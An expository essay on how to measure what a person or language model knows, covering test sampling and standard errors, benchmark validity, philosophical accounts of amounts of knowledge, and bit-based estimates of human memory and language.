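# Measuring How Much a Person or a Language Model Knows

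## What does a test of knowledge actually measure?

A test of knowledge is a set of questions whose answers serve as evidence of what a person or a machine knows. School exams, professional licensing tests and pub quizzes all work this way, as do the tests that companies and governments run on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Psychometrics is the study of mental tests and their scores. Each question or task on a test is called an item, and all the possible questions the test stands for make up its domain. A test rarely covers its whole domain. A driving-theory test with 50 items, for example, stands for everything a driver ought to know about the road, so an examiner who passes a candidate is inferring how the candidate would do on questions the test left out.

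### The score as an estimate

Suppose that a domain contains 20,000 questions, that a computer picks 100 of them at random, and that a candidate answers 70 correctly. Nobody knows what share of the 20,000 the candidate could answer, but 70% is the natural estimate. Its accuracy depends on the luck of the draw. Statisticians express that luck as a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the share in the sample and the share in the domain. For a share p of right answers to n randomly drawn questions it is

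√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from about 61 to 79. If the examiner drew a fresh hundred questions many times over and worked out the interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the candidate's true share.

That is a wide band for a test of a hundred questions, and a pass mark of 65 would fall inside it. Narrowing it is expensive. Because n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions, and even 400 would leave an interval from about 65.5 to 74.5. Comparisons suffer more. If a second candidate scores 75 on a separate draw of 100, the standard error of the difference between the two is about 6.3 points, which is larger than the difference itself. (Giving both candidates the same hundred questions usually helps,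 since neither then has the easier paper.)

The calculation assumes that the domain is defined and that items are drawn from it at random. Some subjects meet both conditions. An examiner can list the capitals of all United Nations member states, or the words in a particular dictionary, and draw from the list. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) write that a tester establishes content validity in this way, by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically within it.

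"General knowledge" meets neither condition. No list of its questions exists, and none could be complete, because there is no end to the truths one could ask about. Quiz writers also make up their questions rather than drawing them from an existing set. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, points out that this is quite unlike sampling individuals from a population. He conjectures that item writers commonly produce their best items first, and that later ones belong less clearly to the domain and start to form separate subtopics. A domain can also run out of questions, as in his example of a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies, though he allows that Haydn's 104 symphonies may be effectively infinite. McDonald still considers the idea of a domain essential to the theory of testing, but he asks testers to justify, for each test, the assumption that a domain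 exists and is large enough.

A test score can depend more on the mix of subjects than on which questions happen to be picked. Suppose one person can answer 90% of all questions about sport and 50% of all questions about history. Her expected score is 70% on a quiz split evenly between the two subjects, 58% if four-fifths of the questions are about history, and 82% if four-fifths are about sport. A rival who can answer 65% of the questions in each subject has an expected score of 65% on all three quizzes, so he beats her only on the one that is mostly history. Asking more questions would reduce sampling error but would not change these expected scores, so the test's designer still has to decide how much of general knowledge is history and how much is sport.

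### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program optimised to predict the next word in a sequence (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). During training, the program processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to words and pieces of words). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The largest models have billions of parameters, and possibly trillions. A model that reliably continues "The capital of Mongolia is" with the right word must hold that fact in its parameters in some form, but not as text that someone could look up.

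To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually make the choice partly random, so the same question can get different answers. They also train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, divides the procedure into decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the replies. A script places each item in a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and records the reply. It then checks the reply against an answer key or passes it to a grader, often another language model. The benchmark score is commonly the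 percentage of correct replies. Details of the procedure affect the score. For example, a prompt may suit one model but not another, in which case the second model's score will understate what it can do.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely known benchmark that covers 57 tasks, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. When it appeared, most models scored close to random guessing, but the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 beat chance by almost 20 percentage points on average.

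The sampling problem also applies to benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions and reporting the standard error beside each score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage tends to obscure this difference. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

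Few benchmark builders have worked this way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 17.1% used random sampling to choose at least some of their items, and 7.0% used no other method. Borrowed items can have hidden peculiarities. For example, examiners who forbid calculators in a mathematics examination will have chosen numbers that are easy to handle, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper behind the statistical software library *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

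Error bars are an improvement, but they do not define the domain that the test is supposed to sample. The formula gives a margin of error for a population from which the items could have been randomly drawn. If some items came from old exam papers and a few graduate students made up the rest, it is hard to say what that population is.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a test-taker's score would be on another day, with other items of the same kind, or with another marker. Psychometricians usually express it as the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between test-takers, and they treat the rest as error. If the scores of a class have a standard deviation of 15 points and the test has a reliability of 0.9, the typical error in one pupil's score is 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 4.7 points.

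*evalci* notes that chance in a language model's choice of words can make its scores on two runs differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. An average score can hide this inconsistency. NIST compared two sets of tasks on which a group of models scored roughly 83%, one consisting of word problems about simple tables and the other of judgements on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. This difference would matter to a user who needs a dependable answer.

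A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Measuring someone's head with a tape gives almost the same figure every morning, but that figure doesn't show how much history they know.

### Constructs and construct validity

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". General knowledge and mathematical ability are examples. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. In their account, the issue arises whenever no body of content or outside standard fully defines the quality being measured, a description that fits general knowledge well.

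Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the reasoning with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology examination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. The investigator therefore looks for evidence that would distinguish the two. If the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better interpretation. No single result settles the matter, and the outside standard may itself be wrong. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl observed that later,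 if three teachers all complained of the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what the scores are taken to mean, not of the test itself. The same history exam may support a sound conclusion about one group of pupils and an unsound one about another. He described two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, as a general knowledge quiz does if it contains no science. Or the scores may depend on something irrelevant, such as difficult prose that lowers the marks of poor readers who know the subject. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, as when candidates guess or when a reading test uses a passage that some of them already know well. Similarly, benchmark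 questions may have been in the text a language model was trained on.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant if the construct is mathematical knowledge but part of the construct if it is a broader "mathematical power".

### Scales and rankings

Even if a test's scores are valid, equal differences between them may not represent equal differences in knowledge. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of third place. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30.

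Someone who gets 70 answers right has ten more than someone who gets 60, just as 100 is ten more than 90, but the two gaps may reflect very different amounts of knowledge. If three candidates score 60, 90 and 95 on an easy test and 10, 30 and 80 on a hard one, both tests rank them in the same order. But because the questions differ in difficulty, the large gap is between the bottom two candidates on the easy test and between the top two on the hard one.

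Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Cronbach and Meehl recount how the mercury column replaced the sense of touch. Its readings were regular and rose almost linearly with the pressure of a gas, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why. Psychology has no comparable theory of knowledge to define its units. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, argues that the field has never seriously tested whether mental attributes are quantities or can only be ranked. Uher (2020), in *Psychometrics is Not Measurement*, lists the same untested assumption among the long-standing criticisms of psychometrics. If the criticism is right, averages of test scores are harder to justify than rankings, because an average treats every point as worth the same.

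In a single ranking, any two systems either tie or one is above the other. One test always produces such a ranking, at least of scores. Several tests may rank the same systems differently, as the quizzes on sport and history showed, and combining them requires deciding how much each test counts.

### Knowledge, capability and intelligence

Knowledge is what a person or a model retains, and capability is what they can do, though people often treat a high score as proof of both, and of intelligence too. A student may have memorised a bicycle repair manual and be unable to fix a puncture, while a model with a search engine can answer questions about events that its parameters hold nothing about. Many tests mix knowledge and capability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that high accuracy on their benchmark requires both extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability, so a wrong answer may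 come from a missing fact or from a failure to reason with facts that the model has. Most users ultimately care about capability. Kearns remarks that they do not really care how a system performs on any particular mathematics benchmark, only whether it can do mathematics.

Intelligence, the contested member of the group, is supposed to be a general property that shows up across many different tasks. Its meaning has tended to change with the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities, along with reaction time and a few other simple measures. The first four correlate with one another and the others do not, so he decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then he finds that a block puzzle explained entirely in mime also correlates strongly with those four, so he has to reconsider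 his definition.

Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether knowledge has an amount, so that one person or model could have more of it than another. The second is whether we can infer that amount, if it exists, from right and wrong answers. The third is whether scores on many different tests produce a single ranking of the people and models that take them.

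## Is there such a thing as the amount a person knows?

Most adults would say that they know more than they did at the age of ten. The philosopher Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, agrees that this is obviously true but argues that nobody has explained what it means. He wants to know what it is to have more knowledge, and he is willing to work with any of the many definitions of knowledge that philosophers have proposed. Most of these start from true belief and add some condition, such as having good reasons for the belief.

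Treanor's question can be answered without numbers. We can tell that one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and the other cannot scratch it, without giving either an amount of hardness. Knowledge may be similar, so he looks only for an ordinal scale.

### Counting what someone knows

The simplest proposal is that whoever has the greater number of true, justified beliefs knows more. Treanor raises several objections to it, some stronger than others.

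People may have infinitely many beliefs. Someone who believes that she has fewer than 100 cousins presumably also believes that she has fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end. Philosophers disagree about whether these are really separate beliefs. If they are, counting cannot tell people apart, because two endless lists of this kind have the same number of entries even when one contains everything on the other and more besides. (There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for the same reason.)

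Anyone who thinks that beliefs are finite can reject that argument, but Treanor's point about ignorance is harder to avoid. Almost everyone accepts that there are infinitely many truths. A person who learns a thousand of them is still ignorant of infinitely many, the same number as before, so if we measure ignorance by counting, nobody's has ever shrunk. Treanor applies this to knowledge by imagining that each of us has an "epistemic complement" who knows all and only the truths that we don't. A ten-year-old's complement knows more than the complement of the adult she becomes, yet both know the same infinite number of truths. *Atoms and Knowledge* compares this to a pie cut into quarters, where one slice is smaller than the other three together but contains as many geometrical points. The amount someone knows therefore cannot be the number of truths they know, although counting might still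 rank people correctly if what they know is finite.

To count beliefs, we also have to know where one stops and the next begins. Treanor borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden. Does he have separate beliefs that it is not in the house and that it is not in Siberia? Beliefs seem to come in groups, since nobody could believe that there is milk in the refrigerator without believing many things about milk, refrigerators and what it means for one thing to be inside another. The philosopher David Lewis compared belief to a map. Any piece of a map of Melbourne that shows Collingwood is east of Fitzroy also shows that the two suburbs adjoin and roughly what shape they are.

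If complicated truths are made of simple ones, we could measure how much a person knows by counting the simple ones, but only if truths stop dividing at some point. "I am wearing a blue jacket and black shoes" contains more truth than "I am wearing a blue jacket", apparently because it is two truths, but the sentence about the jacket also divides. It includes the truths that I am wearing a jacket, that I am wearing something, and that something stands in some spatial relation to something else. Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the division ends at the simplest facts, and that a perfect language could express every truth in terms of them. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* calls the simple objects and properties this would require "characters in a creation myth".

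Treanor thinks that counting such basic truths would give the wrong result even if we could find them. He imagines two people with extraordinary memories. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the 30-volume *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure and remembering each reading, such as about 43 inches on pull number 25,234,344. Treanor stipulates that Jones learns at least one basic truth for every one that Smith learns, and that both totals are finite. He thinks there is no serious doubt that Smith knows more.

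This is Treanor's best argument against measuring a finite being's knowledge by counting, but it rests on an intuition. A sceptic could say that Smith's knowledge is more useful or more interesting than Jones's, and that we are mistaking this for a greater amount of knowledge. Treanor disagrees, arguing that the world is much more like Smith's picture of it than like Jones's.

### Trivial truths

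The same disagreement comes up when philosophers ask what inquiry is for. A traditional view is that inquirers aim at truth. Critics object that inquirers would then have as much reason to memorise a telephone directory as to study physics, so they must be aiming at significant truths. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023) describes one defence, which is that significant truths are far more valuable than insignificant ones. The critics complain that this gives up the idea that true belief itself is what matters.

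Treanor's defence, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), is that some truths are bigger than others. Gold miners prefer nuggets to dust because nuggets contain more gold, so their preference is consistent with wanting only gold. Treanor adds that a sentence is not a unit of truth. "Affan has a daughter and a son" and "Affan has a daughter" are each one sentence, but an inquirer who prefers to learn the first is getting more truth.

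That example works because the longer sentence includes the shorter one, which isn't true of the critics' own examples. A truth about how stars form and a truth about the distance between two grains of sand have almost nothing in common, and without a way to measure them it is hard to tell whether the first is bigger or people just care about it more. Treanor still seems right to make the narrower claim that the critics have assumed the two are the same size without giving a reason.

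### Distance from the actual world

If counting fails, perhaps amounts of knowledge are more like distances. Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a "possible world". Some possible worlds are closer to the actual one than others. If the shirt I am wearing has an even number of threads, then a world in which it has an odd number and everything else is as similar as possible is very close to ours, while a world without electrons is far away.

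A person's knowledge rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. Treanor considers measuring it by the open world most distant from the actual one. The closer that world is, the more the person knows. Two people who start with the same knowledge and then learn one fact each can end up knowing different amounts, because learning that there are electrons brings the most distant open world much closer, while learning about the threads hardly moves it.

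Treanor rejects this account partly because it implies that a lifetime of studying mathematics would add nothing to what a person knows. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so learning a theorem rules out none of them. On this account, learning something that follows from what one already knows would also add nothing. If the facts of chemistry and biology could not have been different without some difference in the smallest particles, someone who knew every fact about those particles, and nothing else, would know no more after studying chemistry and biology.

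He also has a more basic complaint, that nobody has a good account of what the distance is. Philosophers usually say that a near world is one that is similar to ours overall, with some respects mattering more than others. Defining knowledge by distance would therefore only move the difficulty, which he compares to a bubble under a rug.

### Similarity between a mind and the world

Treanor's own proposal uses similarity directly. A portrait of Genghis Khan can be a better or worse likeness even though it leaves most things about him open, such as the year of his birth. On Treanor's account, a person's knowledge is also an incomplete picture, and the more similar the world is to that picture, the more she knows. Because a picture, unlike a possible world, doesn't have to settle every question, she can improve hers by proving a theorem or working out a consequence of what she already knew. The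 account also explains why Smith knows more than Jones.

Treanor presents the proposal as reducing this problem to the problem of explaining similarity, which philosophy has to face anyway. Similarity is itself poorly understood, and he does not claim to have solved the original problem. The proposal's use for measuring knowledge depends partly on whether similarity is easier to explain.

Counting the statements on which two possible worlds disagree doesn't measure how different the worlds are. Treanor cites a proof by the philosopher David Vander Laan that if two worlds disagree on anything, the number of statements they disagree on equals the total number of statements. In a slightly adjusted version of the proof, suppose that two worlds disagree on whether a certain castle has a moat. If they agree on something else, such as that ice floats, they must disagree on the statement "ice floats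 if and only if the castle has a moat". Every agreement has a matching disagreement of this kind, so there are at least as many disagreements as agreements. Since there are infinitely many statements, the number of disagreements equals the total. That number is the same for a world that differs from ours by one moat and for a world with no planets.

Another approach is to judge similarity in each respect separately and then combine the results. Suppose three people, A, B and C, each have a picture of the same city. A's picture of its history is the most accurate, followed by B's and then C's. For geography the order is B, C, A, and for politics it is C, A, B. A beats B in two of the three respects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so ranking them by majority goes in a circle.

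The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this trouble is not limited to majority rule. His theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), is about combining people's preferences into one ranking, but it applies equally to respects of similarity. Suppose a rule must always produce a consistent ranking of three or more options, must put one option above another if it is ahead in every respect, and must compare any two options using only how those two rank in each respect. Arrow showed that under such a rule a single respect decides the overall ranking. Zwart and Franssen apply the theorem to how close a scientific theory is to the truth. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013) applies it to similarity between possible worlds, and concludes that rankings in separate respects cannot determine overall similarity without further assumptions about how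 to measure each respect.

With such assumptions, we could rank the pictures. If we could say how accurate each picture is in each respect, and how much accuracy about history counts relative to accuracy about geography, we could add up the results. But a quiz designer faces the same decision about weighting when setting the proportions of sport and history questions, so similarity looks no easier to measure than knowledge.

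Measuring knowledge by what it enables a person to do would not avoid the problem either. Someone who has read a tourist pamphlet about a ruined castle can find the way from its pantry to its kitchen, and someone who has read the whole *Britannica* can do far more. Treanor agrees, but he asks how to tell where one ability ends and the next begins.

### Knowledge relative to a question

Treanor admits that his account needs a notion of overall similarity that does not depend on context or on anyone's interests. Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing more (about questions)*, drops this requirement and returns to counting. He proposes measuring a person's knowledge relative to a question, by the number of complete answers to it that the person can rule out.

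Suppose the question is who came to the party, and the only possible guests were a and b. A complete answer settles whether each guest came. There are four complete answers: both came, only a came, only b came, or nobody came. Only one of them can be true.

| What the person knows | Complete answers ruled out | Number |
|---|---|---|
| If a came, then b came | Only a | 1 |
| a came | Only b; nobody | 2 |
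| a and b came | Only a; only b; nobody | 3 |

With three possible guests, there are eight possible guest lists. Someone with no information can't rule out any of them, while someone who knows exactly who came can rule out seven. Learning that a particular guest stayed at home rules out four lists, and so does learning that the guest came, so the two count equally.

Much of Treanor's case against counting no longer applies. Most questions that people ask have a finite number of complete answers, and the question determines where one answer ends and another begins. Ignorance is the number of answers still open, so it shrinks as knowledge grows. The table also shows how one fact can add more knowledge than another. The account implies that Jones knows more than Smith about what the tape measure read on each pull, and that Smith knows more about almost everything else. Someone who thinks there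 is a further fact about which of them knows more overall will think this avoids the case rather than settles it.

The numbers are more convincing as a ranking than as amounts. With ten possible guests there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete answers. Finding out about one guest rules out 512 of them and finding out about a second rules out another 256, but when only one guest is in doubt, only one wrong answer is left to rule out. It would be odd to say that learning about the first guest added 512 times as much knowledge as learning about the last. Counting how many times the list of open answers has halved would instead give every guest the same weight, and it would leave the order of any two people unchanged. Habgood-Coote is tempted to treat his measure as having equal units, but he acknowledges that the last step, from two open answers to one, might be a bigger gain than the first.

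He discusses several other difficulties:

- **Comparisons between questions.** If someone rules out three of the four answers to one question and 16 of the 64 answers to another, the count is higher for the second, although she has answered the first completely. Using proportions would avoid this, as would merging the two questions into one. He regards either as a makeshift.
- **Answers that are wrong by different amounts.** Suppose that one person knows only that the number of planets is 7, 8 or 9, and another knows only that it is 8, 100 or 972. Each has three answers left, but the first seems to know more. Habgood-Coote suggests that we have a second question in mind, such as whether there are fewer than 100. It is also a case in which Treanor's notion of similarity seems to fit better.
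- **Infinite questions.** "Which points of space and time contain an electron?" has infinitely many complete answers, and the location of one electron already rules out infinitely many. Here he would count known locations.
- **Empty answers.** Anyone can know that the people who came to the party came to the party. He replies that the context normally calls for names or faces.

Mathematics is a more serious problem for Habgood-Coote's account, which treats a complete answer as a set of possible worlds. The prime numbers are the same in every world, so "Which numbers are prime?" does not divide the worlds. Habgood-Coote leaves this problem to theorists of questions. Until they solve it, his account has the same gap as the one based on distance.

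### Can any two people be compared?

Habgood-Coote thinks the sentence "Dorcas knows more than Xenia" is incomplete, and that the natural response is "What about?" If friends are discussing how to train for a marathon and one says that Lizzie knows much more than Rich, nobody needs to ask, because the question is already clear from the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports a similar view about value, that it makes no sense to call one thing better than another without saying in what respect.

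Treanor would attribute our hesitation over Dorcas and Xenia to the lack of detail about them. Habgood-Coote replies that "Laura knows more about Matisse than Ann does" gives just as little detail but is easy to understand. Breadth doesn't explain the hesitation either, since "Tariq knows a lot more about history than he did" is a broad comparison and sounds fine.

But "I know more than I did when I was ten" sounds fine too, even though it doesn't say what the knowledge is about. Habgood-Coote can allow for this, because he accepts that the context may supply a very general question. A simpler explanation may be that an adult knows more than she did at ten about nearly every subject anyone would ask about, so it hardly matters which question the listener has in mind. A comparison between Dorcas and Xenia may depend much more on the question.

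Treanor doubts that two people's knowledge is ever incomparable, and offers two cases. In the first, it is hard to say whether he or the reader knows more until brain damage leaves him knowing only facts about his home town and its people. The reader then clearly knows more. Treanor thinks there must have been a fact all along about how their knowledge compared, because it is "not even intelligible" that states of knowledge should become incomparable as they get closer in amount. In the second case, it is hard to say whether a topologist or a set theorist knows more mathematics. But someone who isn't a topologist clearly knows less about topology than the set theorist knows about set theory, so knowledge in the two fields can at least sometimes be compared.

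In one strict sense of "knows more", many people are incomparable. In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) study a logic in which one person knows at least as much as another only if she knows everything the other knows. In one example, a closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which way up the penny is, Bob learns which way up the quarter is, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. Each knows something the others don't, so no two are comparable, although any two could work out the state of both coins by talking to each other. On Habgood-Coote's measure they tie, because each rules out two of the four ways the coins can lie.

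Whether Alice and Bob should count as tied depends on what the information is for. Alice can make better bets on the penny, and Bob can make better bets on the quarter. The statistician David Blackwell's classical ordering takes this into account. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) explains that, under this ordering, one source is more informative than another only if it leads to lower expected losses no matter how different mistakes are penalized. By that test, neither Alice's information nor Bob's is more informative than the other's.

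This standard is too strict to be the everyday meaning of "knows more". Adults have forgotten some of what they knew at ten, and Smith never learns what Jones's tape measure read. Even so, a looser version of it casts doubt on the brain-damage argument. Take the two quiz players from the previous section. She was better at sport, and he was better at history. Suppose one player knows more than the other only if they are at least as good in both subjects and better in one. At first the two are incomparable. If an injury gradually destroys her knowledge of sport, he comes out ahead once her share of right answers about sport falls to his 65%. It therefore makes perfect sense that they were incomparable when their knowledge was closer and became comparable as she fell further behind.

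Treanor could object that this rule is too crude, and that a drop from 66% to 65% should not make so much difference. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a similar principle about value, that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but it does not follow that any number of grains is a heap.

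If the topologist and the set theorist knew the same amount of mathematics, learning one more theorem would put the topologist ahead. But one more theorem seems unlikely to settle which of them knows more, and philosophers have drawn different conclusions from cases like this. Some say that the two things are incomparable, some that "more" is too vague to give an answer, and others that they are only roughly equal. Treanor's examples show that people who know quite different things can sometimes be compared, but not that any two people can be.

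### Choosing the questions

Anyone who writes a test of general knowledge chooses the questions used to count what people know. This includes choosing the mix of subjects and how finely to divide each one.

Suppose one person knows exactly which of the two possible guests came to the party but knows nothing about the food, and another knows what the main course was but nothing about the guests. If the menu question distinguishes only fish from meat, there are 4 × 2 = 8 combined answers, of which the first person rules out six and the second rules out four. If it distinguishes eight dishes, there are 32 combined answers, of which the first person rules out 24 and the second rules out 28. The second person now rules out more answers than the first, although neither has learned anything.

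Examiners make the same kind of decision when they ask for dates. Suppose one candidate knows the century of every event on a list but none of the years, while another knows the exact year of half the events and has no idea about the rest. The first candidate will score 100% if the examiner asks for centuries but get hardly any right if the examiner asks for years. The second will score about 50% either way.

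## How much does a person know, and how can one find out?

Each time someone halves the number of remaining possible answers to a question, as with the party guests, she gains one bit, the unit engineers use to measure computer memory. Eight bits make a byte, and a million bytes make a megabyte. Bits about unrelated questions add up, so a researcher could in principle total everything a person has learned and compare it with a language model's total.

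The scientist Robert Hooke tried something similar in 1666. According to Westbury's *On Counting Wisps* (2015), he multiplied his speed of thought by the length of his life and got the equivalent of 2 billion bits for himself. He estimated a twentieth of that for the average person.

### Adding up a lifetime

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer based an estimate on experiments instead. He worked for a telephone research company and, according to Merkle (1988) in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, viewed memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future. He analysed studies in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Because people can guess some answers, he often compared their scores with those of a group that had not studied the material. He attributed the difference to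 memory and divided it by the study time to get a rate in bits per second.

In one of the tests, people guessed the words missing from a passage of prose. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) reports that they got 48% of the words right when the passage was new to them, and 63% when they had already read all of it. Landauer took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount they had retained per word. At their reading speed, this came to 1.2 bits per second.

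For pictures, Landauer used a different model, in which the viewer stores each picture as a random code of fixed length and makes mistakes when two pictures share a code. Suppose that someone has seen 1,000 pictures and has to say which of two others was among them. If the codes are 12 bits long, there are 4,096 possible codes, and the new picture has about a 22% chance of matching one already in memory. The viewer then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is about 11%. With 14-bit codes it falls to about 3%, so the experimenter can estimate the code length from the error rate. Landauer's estimates lay between 10 and 14 bits per picture. Ferrara and colleagues later applied the model to children in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*.

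The rates were around 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Someone who retained 2 bits every second for 16 hours a day would have nearly 3 billion bits after 70 years if she forgot nothing. Landauer estimated that people lose about a billionth of their stored bits each second, though he admitted this was crude. At that rate, she would have about 1.2 billion bits after 70 years, and the total would level off at about 1.3 billion, when she forgot as much each day as she learned. Landauer's own final figure was about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

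The calculation assumes that people retain information throughout their lives at the rate they do in a memory experiment. An attentive person looking at new pictures may well retain 2 bits per second, but most people spend much of the day in familiar rooms, where there is little new to remember.

Smith objects to Landauer's arithmetic because the share of words that people guess correctly does not determine how much information they lack. Suppose half the missing words are obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words. People would guess about half of all the missing words correctly, which Landauer's method would count as 1 bit per word. But an obvious word carries no information and each of the others carries 6 bits, so the average is 3 bits. Smith thinks Landauer's total is about ten times too small.

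Lawrence Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) opens by calling Landauer's estimate "deeply flawed". The reply in the same issue, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), distinguishes what the figure measures from what the brain could hold. Researchers who assume that each connection between brain cells can hold a few bits have put the brain's capacity at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, at least 10,000 times Landauer's figure. Both estimates could be right, since a brain may have unused capacity or store the same thing many times.

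The figure estimates what people remember, but it covers only what the tests could bring out. In *How Big Is Human Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, Dudai (1997) asks how researchers can be sure they are measuring memory itself and "not merely the occasional ability to tap it". He also asks what counts as one item in long-term memory, the same difficulty Treanor raised about beliefs.

### The size of a language

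Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated only how much a person learns about language. They took each part of the language separately and estimated how many possibilities a child must rule out to arrive at adult English.

| What an adult has learned | Basis of the estimate | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 |
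| The sounds that make up each word | 40,000 words and idioms, 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| What each word means | 40,000 words and idioms, 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 words and idioms, 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits. The estimate for grammar comes from counting the ways to group the words in a sentence. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so knowing the right one counts as 1 bit of knowledge. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so knowing the right one counts as 14 bits.

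To estimate what people know about word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, so the researchers inferred that people sort words into about four classes, from rare to common, which takes 2 bits per word. Their formula counts every pair from the same class as an error. But people who guessed would get half of those pairs right, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about two classes, or 1 bit per word.

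That correction hardly changes the total, because word meanings account for 96% of it. Mollica and Piantadosi modeled all possible meanings as a space with 300 dimensions, where learning a word means narrowing its meaning to a small region. They estimated from distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings, that this takes about 1 bit per dimension. For a lower bound, they assumed that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. The matching takes about 554,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the best guess. The estimate of how much a child learns therefore depends on what she is assumed to start with, which researchers have long disputed. Across all five parts, the lower and upper bounds are 0.8 million and 41 million bits.

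Other methods can produce estimates of word knowledge well outside that range. Westbury recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer estimated a person's knowledge of words at 400 million bits, which Westbury found implausibly low.

Even an exact count of bits would not settle who knows more in the everyday sense. Rajan Mahadevan once memorised 31,811 digits of π. At 3.32 bits per digit that is about 106,000 bits, or roughly 150 times the estimate for English grammar. Few people would say that he learned 150 times as much as a child who has mastered the grammar of her language. Like Treanor's man with the tape measure, he had stored a great deal of information about very little. (A short computer program can produce the same digits, so the figure only applies to someone who learns them by heart.)

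### Counting words with a dictionary

Vocabulary is easier to measure because a dictionary lists the words. A tester picks entries at random, finds out what share of them a person knows, and multiplies that share by the total number of entries. Landauer used this method to estimate how many words Stanford students knew.

Suppose a dictionary has 60,000 entries and a student knows 70 of 200 entries chosen at random. She knows 35% of the sample, so we estimate that she knows 21,000 words in the dictionary, with a 95% interval of about 17,000 to 25,000.

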